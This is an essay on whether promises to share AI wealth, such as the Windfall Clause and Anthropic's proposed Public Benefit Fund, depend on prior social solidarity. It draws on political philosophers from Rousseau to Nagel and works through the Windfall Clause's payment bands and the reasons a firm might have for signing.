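# Does sharing AI wealth by prior agreement depend on social solidarity?

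## The circularity objection and what it claims

Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make a few companies and countries very rich want them to promise now that they will share the money later. Such a promise is a form of pre-agreed sharing, which means committing to give part of a gain to others before anyone knows who will gain or how much. The best-known example is the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would bind themselves to donate part of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. Some proposals would share the money only within a country, while others would send it to people in poorer countries. The circularity objection applies to all of them. According to this objection, people keep such promises only if they already feel solidarity with the recipients, yet one aim of the sharing is to create that solidarity.

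In October 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported that the company might soon list on the stock market at a value of up to $2 trillion, at which the 5% would be worth $100 billion. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that the fund would receive another 2% of the shares, at the board's discretion, for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

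Suppose that in ten years the fund holds several hundred billion dollars. Anthropic would own it outright, and its investors would have other uses for the money, so why would Anthropic pay? The United States might by then have millions of unemployed workers, and it would have the power to tax, so why would it let the money go abroad? Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, answered Anthropic's announcement with a promise already limited to the United States: a share of SpaceX stock for "every kid in America", worth close to $11 billion in all. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had spoken in May of prosperity for everyone around the world. But according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the AI companies have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries.

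### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind the objection is much older than AI. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asked how a new people could come to accept laws that demand sacrifices from each of them. People who had grown up under good laws would understand the point of the sacrifices, but a new people lacks that experience. For the laws to take hold, he wrote, "the effect would have to become the cause." The social spirit that the institutions should produce would already have to exist when they were founded.

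1. Large transfers need willing payers.
2. Payers are willing only if they feel solidarity with the recipients.
3. Solidarity between countries, and between hostile groups within a country, is weak.
4. Supporters propose sharing partly in order to create solidarity.
5. The proposal therefore assumes its own result.

Sharing AI wealth by prior agreement requires willing payers almost by definition, provided that "payers" includes voters and governments as well as firms. A court can force a reluctant company to honour a contract, but only while a government upholds the law behind it. Which of these groups must be willing in a given case is an empirical question.

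The second premise, that only solidarity makes payers willing, is also empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. It is easy to make this premise true by definition without meaning to. If "solidarity" just meant willingness to pay, nobody would be willing to pay without it, and the objection would be true but uninformative. The objection makes a substantive claim only if solidarity is one of several possible reasons for paying.

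The claim that solidarity is weak across borders is also empirical, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that national governments have ways to compensate people who lose from economic change, whereas no well-established global institutions redistribute on a large scale between countries. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect inequality within countries to receive more attention than inequality between them, because the domestic incentives are stronger. Both observations concern institutions and incentives, and institutions can be weak even where there is a fair amount of goodwill. A survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* offers some evidence of goodwill, since 64% wanted a global AI fund to begin in the poorest regions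 even if AI had not caused the poverty there. However, most respondents were under 35, and they were dividing an imaginary fund that cost them nothing.

The claim that supporters propose sharing in order to create solidarity only loosely fits what they write. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found calls to redistribute the benefits of AI so as not to threaten social cohesion. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), an early paper on the clause, argues that people whose living standards hold up are less likely to react in ways that destabilise society. Both passages are about preserving an existing order rather than creating new bonds between strangers. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust comes closer in *The Missing Institution*, which argues for a dividend paid to everyone in the world and ends by inviting readers to imagine a global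 economy "grounded in solidarity".

The conclusion follows logically from the premises about payers and about the purpose of sharing. A proposal with a more modest purpose, such as relieving poverty, is not circular, but it still faces the simpler worry that nobody will pay. That worry is just as damaging in practice, and it depends only on the first three premises.

### What solidarity means

Solidarity is a willingness to take on burdens for others because one sees them as fellow members of a group or partners in a common undertaking. This definition is close to that of the philosopher Rainer Forst, who in *Solidarity* (2021) describes a willingness to act with and for others that comes from a shared identity or a common cause. He adds that members of a group expect it of one another precisely when it goes against their narrow self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity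 in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023) gives an everyday example from Philippe Van Parijs, in which a cyclist helps another cyclist board a train, thinking of the other as "one of us".

Solidarity differs from four related ideas. Altruism requires no group, so a driver may stop for a stranger whose car has broken down simply because the stranger needs help. In charity, the giver decides whether to give and how much, as when a shopper drops coins into a collecting tin for earthquake victims. Justice concerns what people owe, whatever they feel, so a shopkeeper who has given a rude customer too little change still owes the difference. Self-interest can also benefit others, as when a householder buys fire insurance to protect herself and her premiums help to rebuild other people's houses.

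Forst would dispute the last example. He finds solidarity even in private car and home insurance, since the members accept that those in need will draw out more than the rest. A policyholder's motive for paying can settle whether she is acting from solidarity. She is if she would stay so that the others remained covered, even when her premium exceeded her own risk, but if she would leave at that point, she is buying protection for herself.

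Philosophers also disagree about whether one-way help can be solidarity. Some classify it as humanitarian aid instead. On their view, a payment from an American AI company to a farmer in Malawi who will never be able to return it could not express solidarity. On the broader definition, it could if the company regarded the farmer as a partner in something they shared. This condition is demanding, and a generous payment can easily fail to meet it.

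Solidarity is also not always benign. Forst remarks that a Mafia family depends on it. Strong bonds within a group can also work against outsiders. A country whose citizens feel close to one another may be more determined to keep an AI fortune at home. The circularity objection is therefore about prior solidarity, which exists before a sharing arrangement, and this solidarity must extend to the people who are supposed to receive the money.

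### Solidarity in AI ethics guidelines

Writers on AI ethics have mostly used the word "solidarity" differently. *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019), a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, defines it as the equal and just sharing of prosperity and burdens. Luengo-Oroz, who worked at the United Nations initiative Global Pulse, wanted developers to assess a system's long-term effects before deploying it. He also suggested several ways to spread the gains, including a tax on robots or automation and a royalty paid to doctors each time someone used a model they had taught to diagnose a disease.

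He was arguing against the neglect of solidarity in AI ethics. Jobin and her co-authors had examined 84 sets of AI principles and found solidarity in 6 of them and transparency in 73. Even 6 may be an overstatement, because the reviewers also counted mentions of "social security" and "cohesion". A second review from the same year, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), counted 10 guidelines under the wider heading of solidarity, inclusion and social cohesion, so the count depends a good deal on what the reviewer includes. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) still finds solidarity poorly represented in AI ethics frameworks.

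Later critics added that the guidelines which do mention solidarity seldom explain it. Existing definitions differ. *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* (Brusseau, 2021) takes solidarity to mean that no one gets left behind, and contrasts it with fairness because a lottery for a scarce medical treatment is fair but leaves the losers untreated. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's draft glossary entry, *Solidarity*, extends the term to protecting the environment.

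Most of these definitions describe solidarity as an outcome. If solidarity means the sharing of prosperity, then sharing depends on solidarity by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Whether sharing depends on solidarity is a real question only if solidarity is a motive that a payer may have or lack.

### Stages of sharing and substitutes for solidarity

The circularity objection concerns whether rich companies and countries will share AI wealth, not whether they owe it to others. Forst holds that people who take part in the same economic order owe each other justice across national borders, whether or not they feel any attachment. Even if he is right, the companies and countries that owe the money may never pay it. Rousseau made the same point about justice in general: without sanctions, a just man who keeps the rules merely loses out to those who ignore them. A moral argument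 alone therefore does not answer the objection, although a payer who believes that the money is owed may pay for that reason.

Sharing takes place in three stages: agreeing to share, deciding who receives, and paying once the gain has arrived. Solidarity may matter at only some of these stages. Anthropic was able to pledge its 5% before anyone knew what the shares would be worth, and a pledge is easier to make when nobody yet feels the loss. On recipients, the company has so far said only that the fund might give to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". By the time payment is due, the givers know exactly how much they will lose.

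At each stage something other than solidarity may do the work. A substitute for solidarity is anything else that makes payers share, and five of them recur:

- Insurance. A company that does not know whether it will win the AI race may promise to share its winnings if its rivals promise the same.
- Bargaining power. The recipients may control something that the payers want. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists geopolitical aims, such as stronger partnerships on AI governance, among the usual motives for passing AI's benefits to other countries.
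- Fear of unrest. Yelizarova observes that societies built many of their welfare systems because the cost of doing nothing had become too high, and she expects a crisis to force the issue again.
- Legal enforcement. A court or a tax authority can make a payer pay.
- A belief that the recipients own a share. Yelizarova says that her dividend is not charity, because AI rests on public data and on knowledge that humanity accumulated over a long time. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46% of respondents gave this shared knowledge as the reason to share AI's benefits, while 32% chose compensation for lost jobs.

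If any of these substitutes can sustain a large transfer, payers do not need to feel solidarity, and the objection loses its second premise. But some substitutes cover fewer people than others. People in a poor and distant country often have little to bargain with, and unrest there may not frighten a company in San Francisco. Legal enforcement covers anyone the law names, but someone must first pass the law or sign the contract, so a motive is still needed at the stage of agreement. Of the five, only the belief in common ownership inherently covers everyone. It is also the least tested, since people can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. The same three stages and five substitutes apply to every case examined below, from Alaska's oil dividend to the exchange of flu viruses for vaccines.

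### When the circle is not vicious

Even if every substitute for solidarity fails, the circularity need not rule out an agreement. Rousseau's solution was a lawgiver who claimed divine authority and so obtained obedience before the social spirit existed. But he also quoted Montesquieu's remark that rulers first establish institutions, and the institutions later shape the rulers. The political scientist Bo Rothstein relies on a similar sequence in *Creating a Sustainable Solidaristic Society* (2011). He argues that institutions shape what people later take to be their interests and norms, so a society can produce more equality by designing its institutions well. Others think the stronger influence runs from trust to institutions. *Historical Trust Levels Predict Current Welfare State Design*, a comparison of 76 countries, treats high trust as a necessary condition for a successful universal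 welfare state, though it does not rule out that the welfare state then adds to trust.

To compare these views, suppose that voters in a rich country accept sending $1 billion of AI gains abroad this year. If the experience makes them accept 50% more each year, the annual sum passes $50 billion in the eleventh year. If it makes them accept 20% less each year, the sum falls to about $0.1 billion by then. If they accept nothing at the start, the sum stays at zero in both cases. So the circle is vicious when there is no solidarity to begin with or when paying reduces whatever there is. Finding out whether either is true requires observation, because the form of the argument doesn't settle it.

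The figures also point to a problem specific to sudden wealth. A little solidarity grows only through repeated payments, and an AI fortune built up within a few years would leave time for very few of them. A commitment like the Windfall Clause requires nothing until profits are enormous, so people get no practice before the first payment tests whether they will give up a great deal. Yelizarova would start small, with an income floor for the poorest communities that rises and spreads over time. Her reasons are practical, to help people early and to build legitimacy, but this design would also give solidarity some years to grow before the largest sums were due.

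## Philosophers on whether redistribution needs fellow-feeling

Political philosophers have argued for decades about the central claim of the circularity objection, that people will pay willingly only if they feel solidarity with the recipients. Most had the welfare state or aid to poor countries in mind. They often discuss whether people have a duty to share together with what would move them to do it. The objection concerns only motivation, but beliefs about duty can affect motivation. Some philosophers think the duty exists only among people who already share a nation or a government, and a person who accepts that view has less reason to send money abroad.

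### Shared nationality as a source of trust

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, has made the best-known case that solidarity must come before redistribution. In *On Nationality* (1995) he described a nation as a community whose members believe they belong together and who share a history, a homeland and a public culture.

1. In a democracy, redistribution survives only if many of the people who pay for it vote for it.
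2. People vote for it when they trust others to pay their share, to claim honestly and to return the support later.
3. Among millions of strangers, such trust depends on an identity that reaches across classes, regions and religions.
4. Only nationality provides an identity of that kind.

If all this is true, large-scale redistribution needs a shared nationality, and redistribution across borders will stay small. For example, a nurse in Leeds might vote for higher taxes to support former miners in Wales whom she has never met, because she thinks of them as fellow citizens who would do the same for hospital workers.

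The last premise is the easiest to doubt. In *The Future Soul of Europe*, Føllesdal examines Miller's argument as it applies to the European Union. He agrees that the EU needs extensive trust if its members are to comply with common rules, but he is unconvinced by the argument that only nationality can provide it. Competent administration is another source. If the nurse knows that the tax office catches cheats, she needs less faith in the honesty of strangers.

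Fellow-feeling is also only part of the nurse's motive. She expects the miners to support her own claims one day, so her vote is partly insurance. An American taxpayer can't expect the same from a farmer in Malawi. If Miller is right about why people support redistribution at home, a payment abroad lacks both the shared identity and the prospect of support in return.

Miller thinks nationality affects duties as well as motives. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he imagined two countries, Affluenza and Ecologia, which start with equal resources per head. Affluenza uses up its resources quickly, while Ecologia conserves them and is richer after some years. Miller considers it unfair that a rule of global equality would make Ecologia hand over part of what it had saved. He accepts a duty to protect basic human rights everywhere, but not a duty to equalise. Critics reply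 that nationality is morally arbitrary, since nobody chooses where to be born. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller answers that this charge begs the question, and that national membership can be a legitimate source of special obligations.

The story of Ecologia only partly fits AI wealth. A country may owe its lead partly to decades of spending on universities, but its companies also trained their models on text from all over the world and bought chips made abroad.

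In *The Strains of Commitment* (2017), a collection they edited, Keith Banting and Will Kymlicka separate the kind of solidarity that redistribution needs from two others. Civic solidarity is a willingness to live together in peace and tolerance. Democratic solidarity is support for equal rights and equal participation in politics. Redistributive solidarity is support for transfers to the poor and for everyone's access to social programmes. A voter can be content with immigrant neighbours and defend their right to vote, yet still want to exclude them from housing benefit. Kymlicka's *Solidarity in diverse societies* (2015) discusses the fear of a "progressive's dilemma", in which immigration may weaken the national identity that postwar supporters of the welfare state appealed to. The distinction between these kinds of solidarity means that sympathy for foreigners, or support for their human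 rights, is poor evidence of a willingness to share AI wealth with them.

Unlike Miller, Banting and Kymlicka put much of their effort into asking how politics builds or erodes solidarity. In *The political sources of solidarity in diverse societies* (2015), they look for its sources in the sense of political community, in political agents, and in institutions and policies. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2017) of the collection they edited, they suggest that groups and parties fought for welfare states, which are now sustained by a national solidarity that democratic and welfare institutions helped to create. Jacob Levy, a contributor to the collection, goes further and denies that national solidarity is necessary, because competition between parties can itself produce justice.

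On this account, an agreement to share wealth within a country would not require the rich to feel affection for the poor, provided poor voters can outvote them. This applies much less across borders, because people in Malawi, for example, cannot vote in American elections.

### Duties that depend on shared institutions

Other philosophers begin with institutions. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* traces most of the modern debate about justice between countries to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Its most controversial part is the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Suppose that a country can choose among three tax systems:

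| Tax system | Best-off group earns | Worst-off group earns |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $100,000 | $28,000 |
| C | $200,000 | $25,000 |

The principle selects B. The gap is wider than under A, but the worst-off have more than they would under either alternative.

Rawls thought his difference principle expressed a form of fraternity. People who accept it do not want to gain unless the less fortunate gain too, much as members of a family may not want to prosper at the expense of the rest. He conceded that nobody can expect family affection in a large society. The principle does not require such affection, because tax law can apply it to people who feel nothing for one another.

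Rawls returns to motives when he asks whether a just society would last. In his view, people should not agree to a principle unless they could still honour it in the circumstances where they would lose most by it. He called this burden the strains of commitment, a phrase Banting and Kymlicka took for their title. He also expected people who grow up under just institutions, and benefit from them, to want to uphold them. A company that promised to give away half of a future AI fortune would face the same strains when the fortune arrived, and its shareholders would not have grown up under the arrangement and learned to want to uphold it.

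In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) Rawls declined to extend the difference principle to the world. He accepted a duty to assist societies whose circumstances prevent them from running decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can. If two such countries start out equally wealthy, and one industrialises while the other prefers a slower life, the richer owes the poorer nothing for the difference. Rawls thought that fellow-feeling was weaker between peoples than within them, but that it could grow as peoples worked together in common institutions.

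Nagel (2015), in *El problema de la justicia global*, the Spanish version of his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", defends a similar limit with a different argument. He starts from Hobbes's idea that just institutions need large numbers of people to coordinate, and that no one can count on the others to comply unless a government enforces the rules. This is true even if most people want to be fair, since a few defectors can destabilise the system. Goodwill without institutions therefore achieves little, so more solidarity would not solve this problem for supporters of sharing AI wealth.

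Nagel argues that a state both forces its citizens to obey its laws and claims to act in their name. Citizens are therefore subjects and, in a sense, joint makers of those laws, which entitles them to ask why the laws should leave some of them with so much less than others. A country's immigration law may affect a foreigner's life just as deeply, but the state owes him no such justification because it does not expect him to accept the law as his own. A rich country does have duties of rescue beyond its borders and must respect basic human rights. But Nagel thinks that if every poor society reached a minimum standard of living, no duty to redistribute between countries would remain. He also thinks nobody has to create the common government that would bring stronger duties, just as nobody has to marry and have children.

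Nagel finds it hard to choose between this view and its rivals, and says only that it is probably right. He develops it partly because most people in rich countries accept it, so it will affect what happens whether or not it is true.

Nagel admits that being born into a particular society is as arbitrary as being born into a particular family. *Indifference to the World* (2005), a libertarian critique in the Mises Review, argues that Nagel's defence of Rawls exposes an unfounded premise beneath all of Rawls's theory. Nagel's emphasis on acting in people's name also seems to have the awkward consequence that a power ruling by force alone, without claiming authority, would owe its victims less than a government does. He partly answers this in a footnote, saying that colonial and occupying governments do claim authority over the people they rule and so owe them justice.

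Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel object to Nagel's sharp division between full justice inside the state and bare humanitarian concern outside it. In their reply, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla* (2006), they argue that even without a world state, bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization can have duties that go beyond emergency relief but fall short of equality. Nagel had considered such a sliding scale and found it less plausible than either extreme.

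Andrea Sangiovanni, a political philosopher, also focuses on institutions but bases citizens' duties to one another on reciprocity rather than coercion. In "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007), he imagined an attack that disables a country's police and army while its citizens go on paying taxes and obeying the law. He argued that their duties to one another would survive. He concluded that citizens owe one another a fair return because together they maintain the goods that everyone's life depends on, such as security and a working legal system.

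### Whether an AI sharing agreement would create such duties

Suppose twenty rich countries and sixty poorer ones sign a treaty. Each rich country will pay into a common fund a tenth of whatever tax it collects from AI companies above some high threshold. If duties of justice depend on shared institutions, as some philosophers argue, the treaty might itself be such an institution, and the signatories might come to owe one another more than it requires.

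Nagel regards treaties between sovereign states as "pure" contracts, bargained between parties who pursue their own interests. If a treaty set up a fund to share AI wealth, rich countries would have to keep their word, but they would acquire no general duty to reduce inequality. That would change if the fund gained the power to tax companies directly and to enforce its decisions in the name of everyone affected. He expects rich countries to anticipate this. They want more effective international institutions for their own purposes, but they fear the claims that people could make on a body with real authority, so they would have a reason to keep the fund weak.

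As Miklosi (2016) notes, some theories base duties of justice on cooperation rather than coercion, and apply them to any cooperative scheme that distributes important benefits and burdens. The treaty would fit that description if the poorer countries cooperate in something and do not simply receive money. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue that they already do. Poorer countries supply minerals for the hardware and much of the low-paid and sometimes traumatic labour behind AI systems, but risk missing the benefits. Sahebi and Formosa see this as part of a wider pattern, and cite an estimate that rich countries drew $242 trillion in resources and labour from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015, about 30 times the aid they gave. The estimate values the labour and materials at rich-country rates, so it measures what would have been paid for them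 in a different world economy.

Nagel concludes that trade alone does not give him and the worker in the Philippines who assembles his computer a claim to equal treatment. Sangiovanni's account, based on reciprocity, leaves more room for such a claim, but the claim is limited because the worker helps to produce a computer, not to maintain the American legal system. On his view, poorer countries would have a stronger claim only if they helped to sustain something that rich countries depend on, for example by enforcing safety rules for AI.

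Sangiovanni also describes solidarity itself as a form of joint action, in the volume to which Forst contributed a chapter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions for it. Participants identify with one another, perhaps because of a shared role or cause. Each intends to do a part in overcoming some serious adversity, and they commit themselves to sharing one another's fate and respecting one another's will. They also trust one another to do the same. Villagers who rebuild their homes together after a fire meet these conditions, whatever their ancestry or religion. In *Solidarity as Joint Action* (2015), Sangiovanni questions whether shared identity or experience is necessary or sufficient for social justice.

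The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a drawback of his account with an example. If people in France protest against the closure of the refugee camps in Calais, and the refugees don't know about the protest, the protesters are in solidarity with one another but not with the refugees. Similarly, governments that set up an AI fund among themselves and then sent money to Malawi would be in solidarity with one another but not with Malawians. A treaty that gave every signatory a task, and committed each to pay if the fortune arose in its country, would come much closer to joint action.

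Even then, the duties and the solidarity would arise only after the countries had signed, so they might explain why a government was still paying in the tenth year but not why it joined. On this approach, the circularity objection is weaker against continued payment but still has its full force against the initial agreement.

### Duties that hold without solidarity

Peter Singer, Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge reject the idea that duties to share stop at the border. Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) makes the simplest argument. Suffering and death from a lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad, and people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in even if it ruins his clothes, and distance makes no moral difference. Singer wrote during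 the refugee crisis in East Bengal, when Britain had given £14.75 million in aid but expected to lose £440 million on developing the Concorde airliner. He took the comparison as evidence of how far people fell short of their duty, not as a reason to think the duty was smaller.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that Rawls's difference principle should apply to the world economy, beyond the limits Rawls set, because trade and investment had made that economy a scheme of cooperation. He also argued, without relying on trade, that no country deserves the oil beneath its soil, so people who did not know where they would live would agree to share the value of natural resources. AI is harder to classify than oil because skilled people have to build it, though Yelizarova's point about shared knowledge makes the two more alike.

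Pogge relies on a duty not to harm. Sahebi and Formosa summarise three links that he draws between rich countries and the world's poor: a shared history of colonialism and slavery, dependence on natural resources that rich countries and their companies largely exploit, and a single economic order that maintains inequality. On this view, a rich country that upholds such an order and pays the poor is compensating them, like a factory owner who poisons a river and pays the people downstream. Pogge also designed a scheme for sharing by prior agreement, the Global Resources Dividend. Countries would pay a small share of the value of the resources they used or sold, raising up to about 1% of world income in total, or roughly $300 billion a year when he proposed it. Other countries would put tariffs on the exports of any country that refused to pay.

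All three can accept that people in rich countries feel little for people in poor ones. That lack of feeling would help explain why a government failed to pay, but it would not excuse the failure.

Michael Walzer doubts that duty and feeling are so separate. In *Global and Local Justice* he accepts a duty to help people in trouble but traces it to fellow-feeling, the recognition of others as people like us, whose troubles might be ours. He points to the aid that ordinary people send after floods and earthquakes. This aid suggests that a thin solidarity already extends across borders. But people responding to a disaster appeal are asked for one small gift, whereas a windfall agreement could require large payments for decades.

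In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller (2013) raises a different objection, about feasibility. He argues that philosophers should attend to what people think is fair and defend only principles that people could apply in the real world. If voters will never accept global equality, he would say, it is a poor principle of justice for their world.

The answer is that being unwilling to do something differs from being unable to do it. A landlord who won't return his tenants' deposits unless a court forces him does not gain a right to keep them. People may never be very honest either, but anyone who predicts this already has a standard of honesty in mind. I think this answer is right about duties.

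Miller's point is stronger as advice about institutions. A fund that relies on a motive people lack will run short of money, even if the duty behind it is sound. Pogge seems to have added the tariffs for this reason. He also argued that moral conviction can move governments, citing the nineteenth-century campaigners who pressed Britain into suppressing the slave trade. They acted for people who were not their compatriots and could not repay them.

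### Solidarity made by law and politics

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas agreed with Miller that democracies need solidarity, but denied that it has to exist beforehand. In "Why Europe Needs a Constitution" (2001) he argued that national solidarity was itself artificial. In the nineteenth century, people who had been loyal to a village, a region or a dynasty came to see themselves as citizens of a nation, and to accept sacrifices for compatriots they would never meet. Common laws, elections and public debate did much to bring this about. He saw no reason why a process that had created solidarity among strangers within France or Germany had to stop at the border. He thought a European constitution could hasten it, provided that a Europe-wide civil society and public debate developed alongside.

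Habermas imagined a gradual process in which a little common politics produced a little solidarity, which then made more common politics possible. Unlike Rousseau, he did not need a lawgiver with divine authority.

The main objection is that nations formed through more than law and debate. Habermas himself named national history-writing, mass communication and compulsory military service among the means, and schools were another. According to official 1863 figures reported in Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976), about a quarter of France's population lived in communes where people spoke no French. The state spent the following decades teaching their children a common language and a common past. Wars gave citizens an enemy and a shared danger. An AI fund would have no schools or army, and it might have only a few years to build solidarity. The examples show that institutions can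 create solidarity among strangers, but not whether law and debate could do it alone.

Nagel partly agrees. He thinks that a genuine European federation with an elected government would eventually develop a European politics, even if Europeans did not begin as a single people. He thinks the obstacle is that Europeans do not want to submit to the stronger demands for justice that such a government would bring. He therefore expects powerful institutions to come before fair ones, as when the founders of the United States protected slavery to secure the union. He speculates that global justice is most likely to come about through unjust global institutions that the strongest states find tolerable and that others later reform.

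### What each view predicts about a windfall agreement

These views lead to different expectations about the treaty between twenty rich countries and sixty poorer ones. If Miller is right, governments may sign while the cost is distant, but voters will cut the payments or redirect them to compatriots once the sums become large. Generous payments over many years to foreigners the payers did not identify with would be evidence against his view, especially if the payers gained nothing in return and no court could compel them to pay.

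Nagel's account suggests that rich countries will accept a limited contract that serves their interests but resist giving the fund any authority of its own. If the fund acquires authority anyway, demands for a fairer division will probably follow. Sangiovanni's work suggests that an agreement should last longer if poorer countries contribute something the payers need than if they wait for donations.

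Singer, Beitz and Pogge make claims about what people owe. These claims predict behavior only if people tend to act on what they believe they owe. If they do, payments should be larger and more reliable where the payers accept that the recipients own a share of the wealth, or that they themselves have wronged the recipients, even if they feel no closeness to them.

Habermas would expect willingness to pay to start low and to rise among people who make rules together and argue about them in public. He would expect bank transfers alone to have little effect on it. If willingness to pay stayed flat or fell after decades of common institutions, and no war or national schooling explained the difference, his view would be hard to defend.

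## The Windfall Clause: what firms would sign and why

The Windfall Clause needs only a company's signature, whereas a treaty to share AI wealth needs the consent of governments and, in democracies, of their voters. If companies signed for their own reasons and courts held them to it, money could reach poorer countries even if no one in a rich country felt solidarity with the people there.

The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which proposed a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom suggested that a company could act on the principle by promising to share with everyone whatever it earned above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost the company almost nothing to make, because it would almost certainly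 never earn that much. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the details in the full report *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They offered their numbers as an illustration and wrote that they were not very confident that firms ought to adopt the clause.

### What a firm would owe

A firm would donate part of its annual pre-tax profit to a separate body, which would pass the money on. The rate depends on the profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The right-hand column applies the bands to the 2025 world economy.

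| Band of profit, as a share of gross world product | Share the firm donates | Band in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $118 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $11.8 trillion |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. Divided among 10 billion people, that would be about $49 each for the year, which would help a poor family in Malawi but be far too little to replace an American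 worker's lost wages.

The dollar figures in the table use the estimate of 2025 world output in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, $118.2 trillion. The IMF projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. In 2018 the only company above the lowest band was Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, while Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. At least two technology companies have since risen above that band. Apple made a pre-tax profit of $132.7 billion in the year to September 2025 and would owe roughly $145 million. Microsoft earned $123.6 billion in the year to June 2025 and would owe roughly $55 million. Both are far below the 20% band. Payments depend on profits rather than market value, so a company worth $2 trillion, the figure reported for Anthropic, would owe nothing in a year when it earned less than about $120 billion.

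The 1% band is partly for practice. A firm at the top of it in 2025 would have owed $10.6 billion on a profit of $1.18 trillion, less than 1%. O'Keefe and colleagues think a firm is unlikely to jump from the lowest band to the 20% band, so it would get used to paying and the distributing body would have time to set itself up. A firm that had already paid small sums would also find it harder to tell a court that it never meant the promise seriously.

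### Why a firm might sign

The main attraction is that signing is cheap. The short version of *The Windfall Clause* puts the expected cost at $649 million, on the assumption that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion in 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Investors value distant payments less than immediate ones, so the calculation takes off 10% for each year of waiting, about what investors in internet software expect to earn. The whole stream of payments is then worth $64.9 billion today, and a 1% chance of having to make them costs $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in cash. (The usual way of discounting, dividing by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, gives about $1.08 billion.)

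The result depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and distant. A firm that saw a 10% chance of making the same profits in ten years would face an expected cost of about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this problem and call their project time-sensitive. They also point out that managers have a duty to shareholders, so a firm should be less willing to sign the better its prospects. The clause will therefore appeal most to the firms least likely to have to pay.

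In return for this cost, a firm would gain goodwill. Customers might prefer it, and the goodwill would start at signing, decades before any large payment. The firm might also recruit more cheaply, because AI researchers are scarce and some have protested against their employers' projects. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, although a gap that wide probably also reflects other differences between the firms.

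A firm might also sign out of fear. A government facing mass unemployment and one immensely rich company could tax the company heavily or seize it. Something similar happened in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

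Rivals might also sign as insurance against losing the race. In the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms benefit most from joining when competition between AI developers is most dangerous. But this motive only gives a firm a reason to share with the other firms in the race, so it would be enough for the winner to compensate the losers' shareholders.

A firm can act on any of these motives without caring about the recipients. Goodwill is a partial exception because it requires somebody to care. A researcher who accepts a lower salary to work for a generous company presumably values what the company gives away. The firm then relies on solidarity, or at least altruism, among its staff and customers. If they care mostly about their compatriots, a clause that paid only compatriots would earn the same goodwill.

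The legal case for the clause also depends on its being cheap. Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors may give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable. Delaware courts use the federal tax limit as a guide, which lets a company deduct charitable gifts of up to 10% of its income. In the one case on this question, the courts approved a gift to a museum worth 7% of the company's income on one valuation and 15% to 17% on another. Under the clause, a very rich firm could owe far more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a judge should assess the promise as it stood at signing. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but nobody could have called them excessive when they were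 granted.

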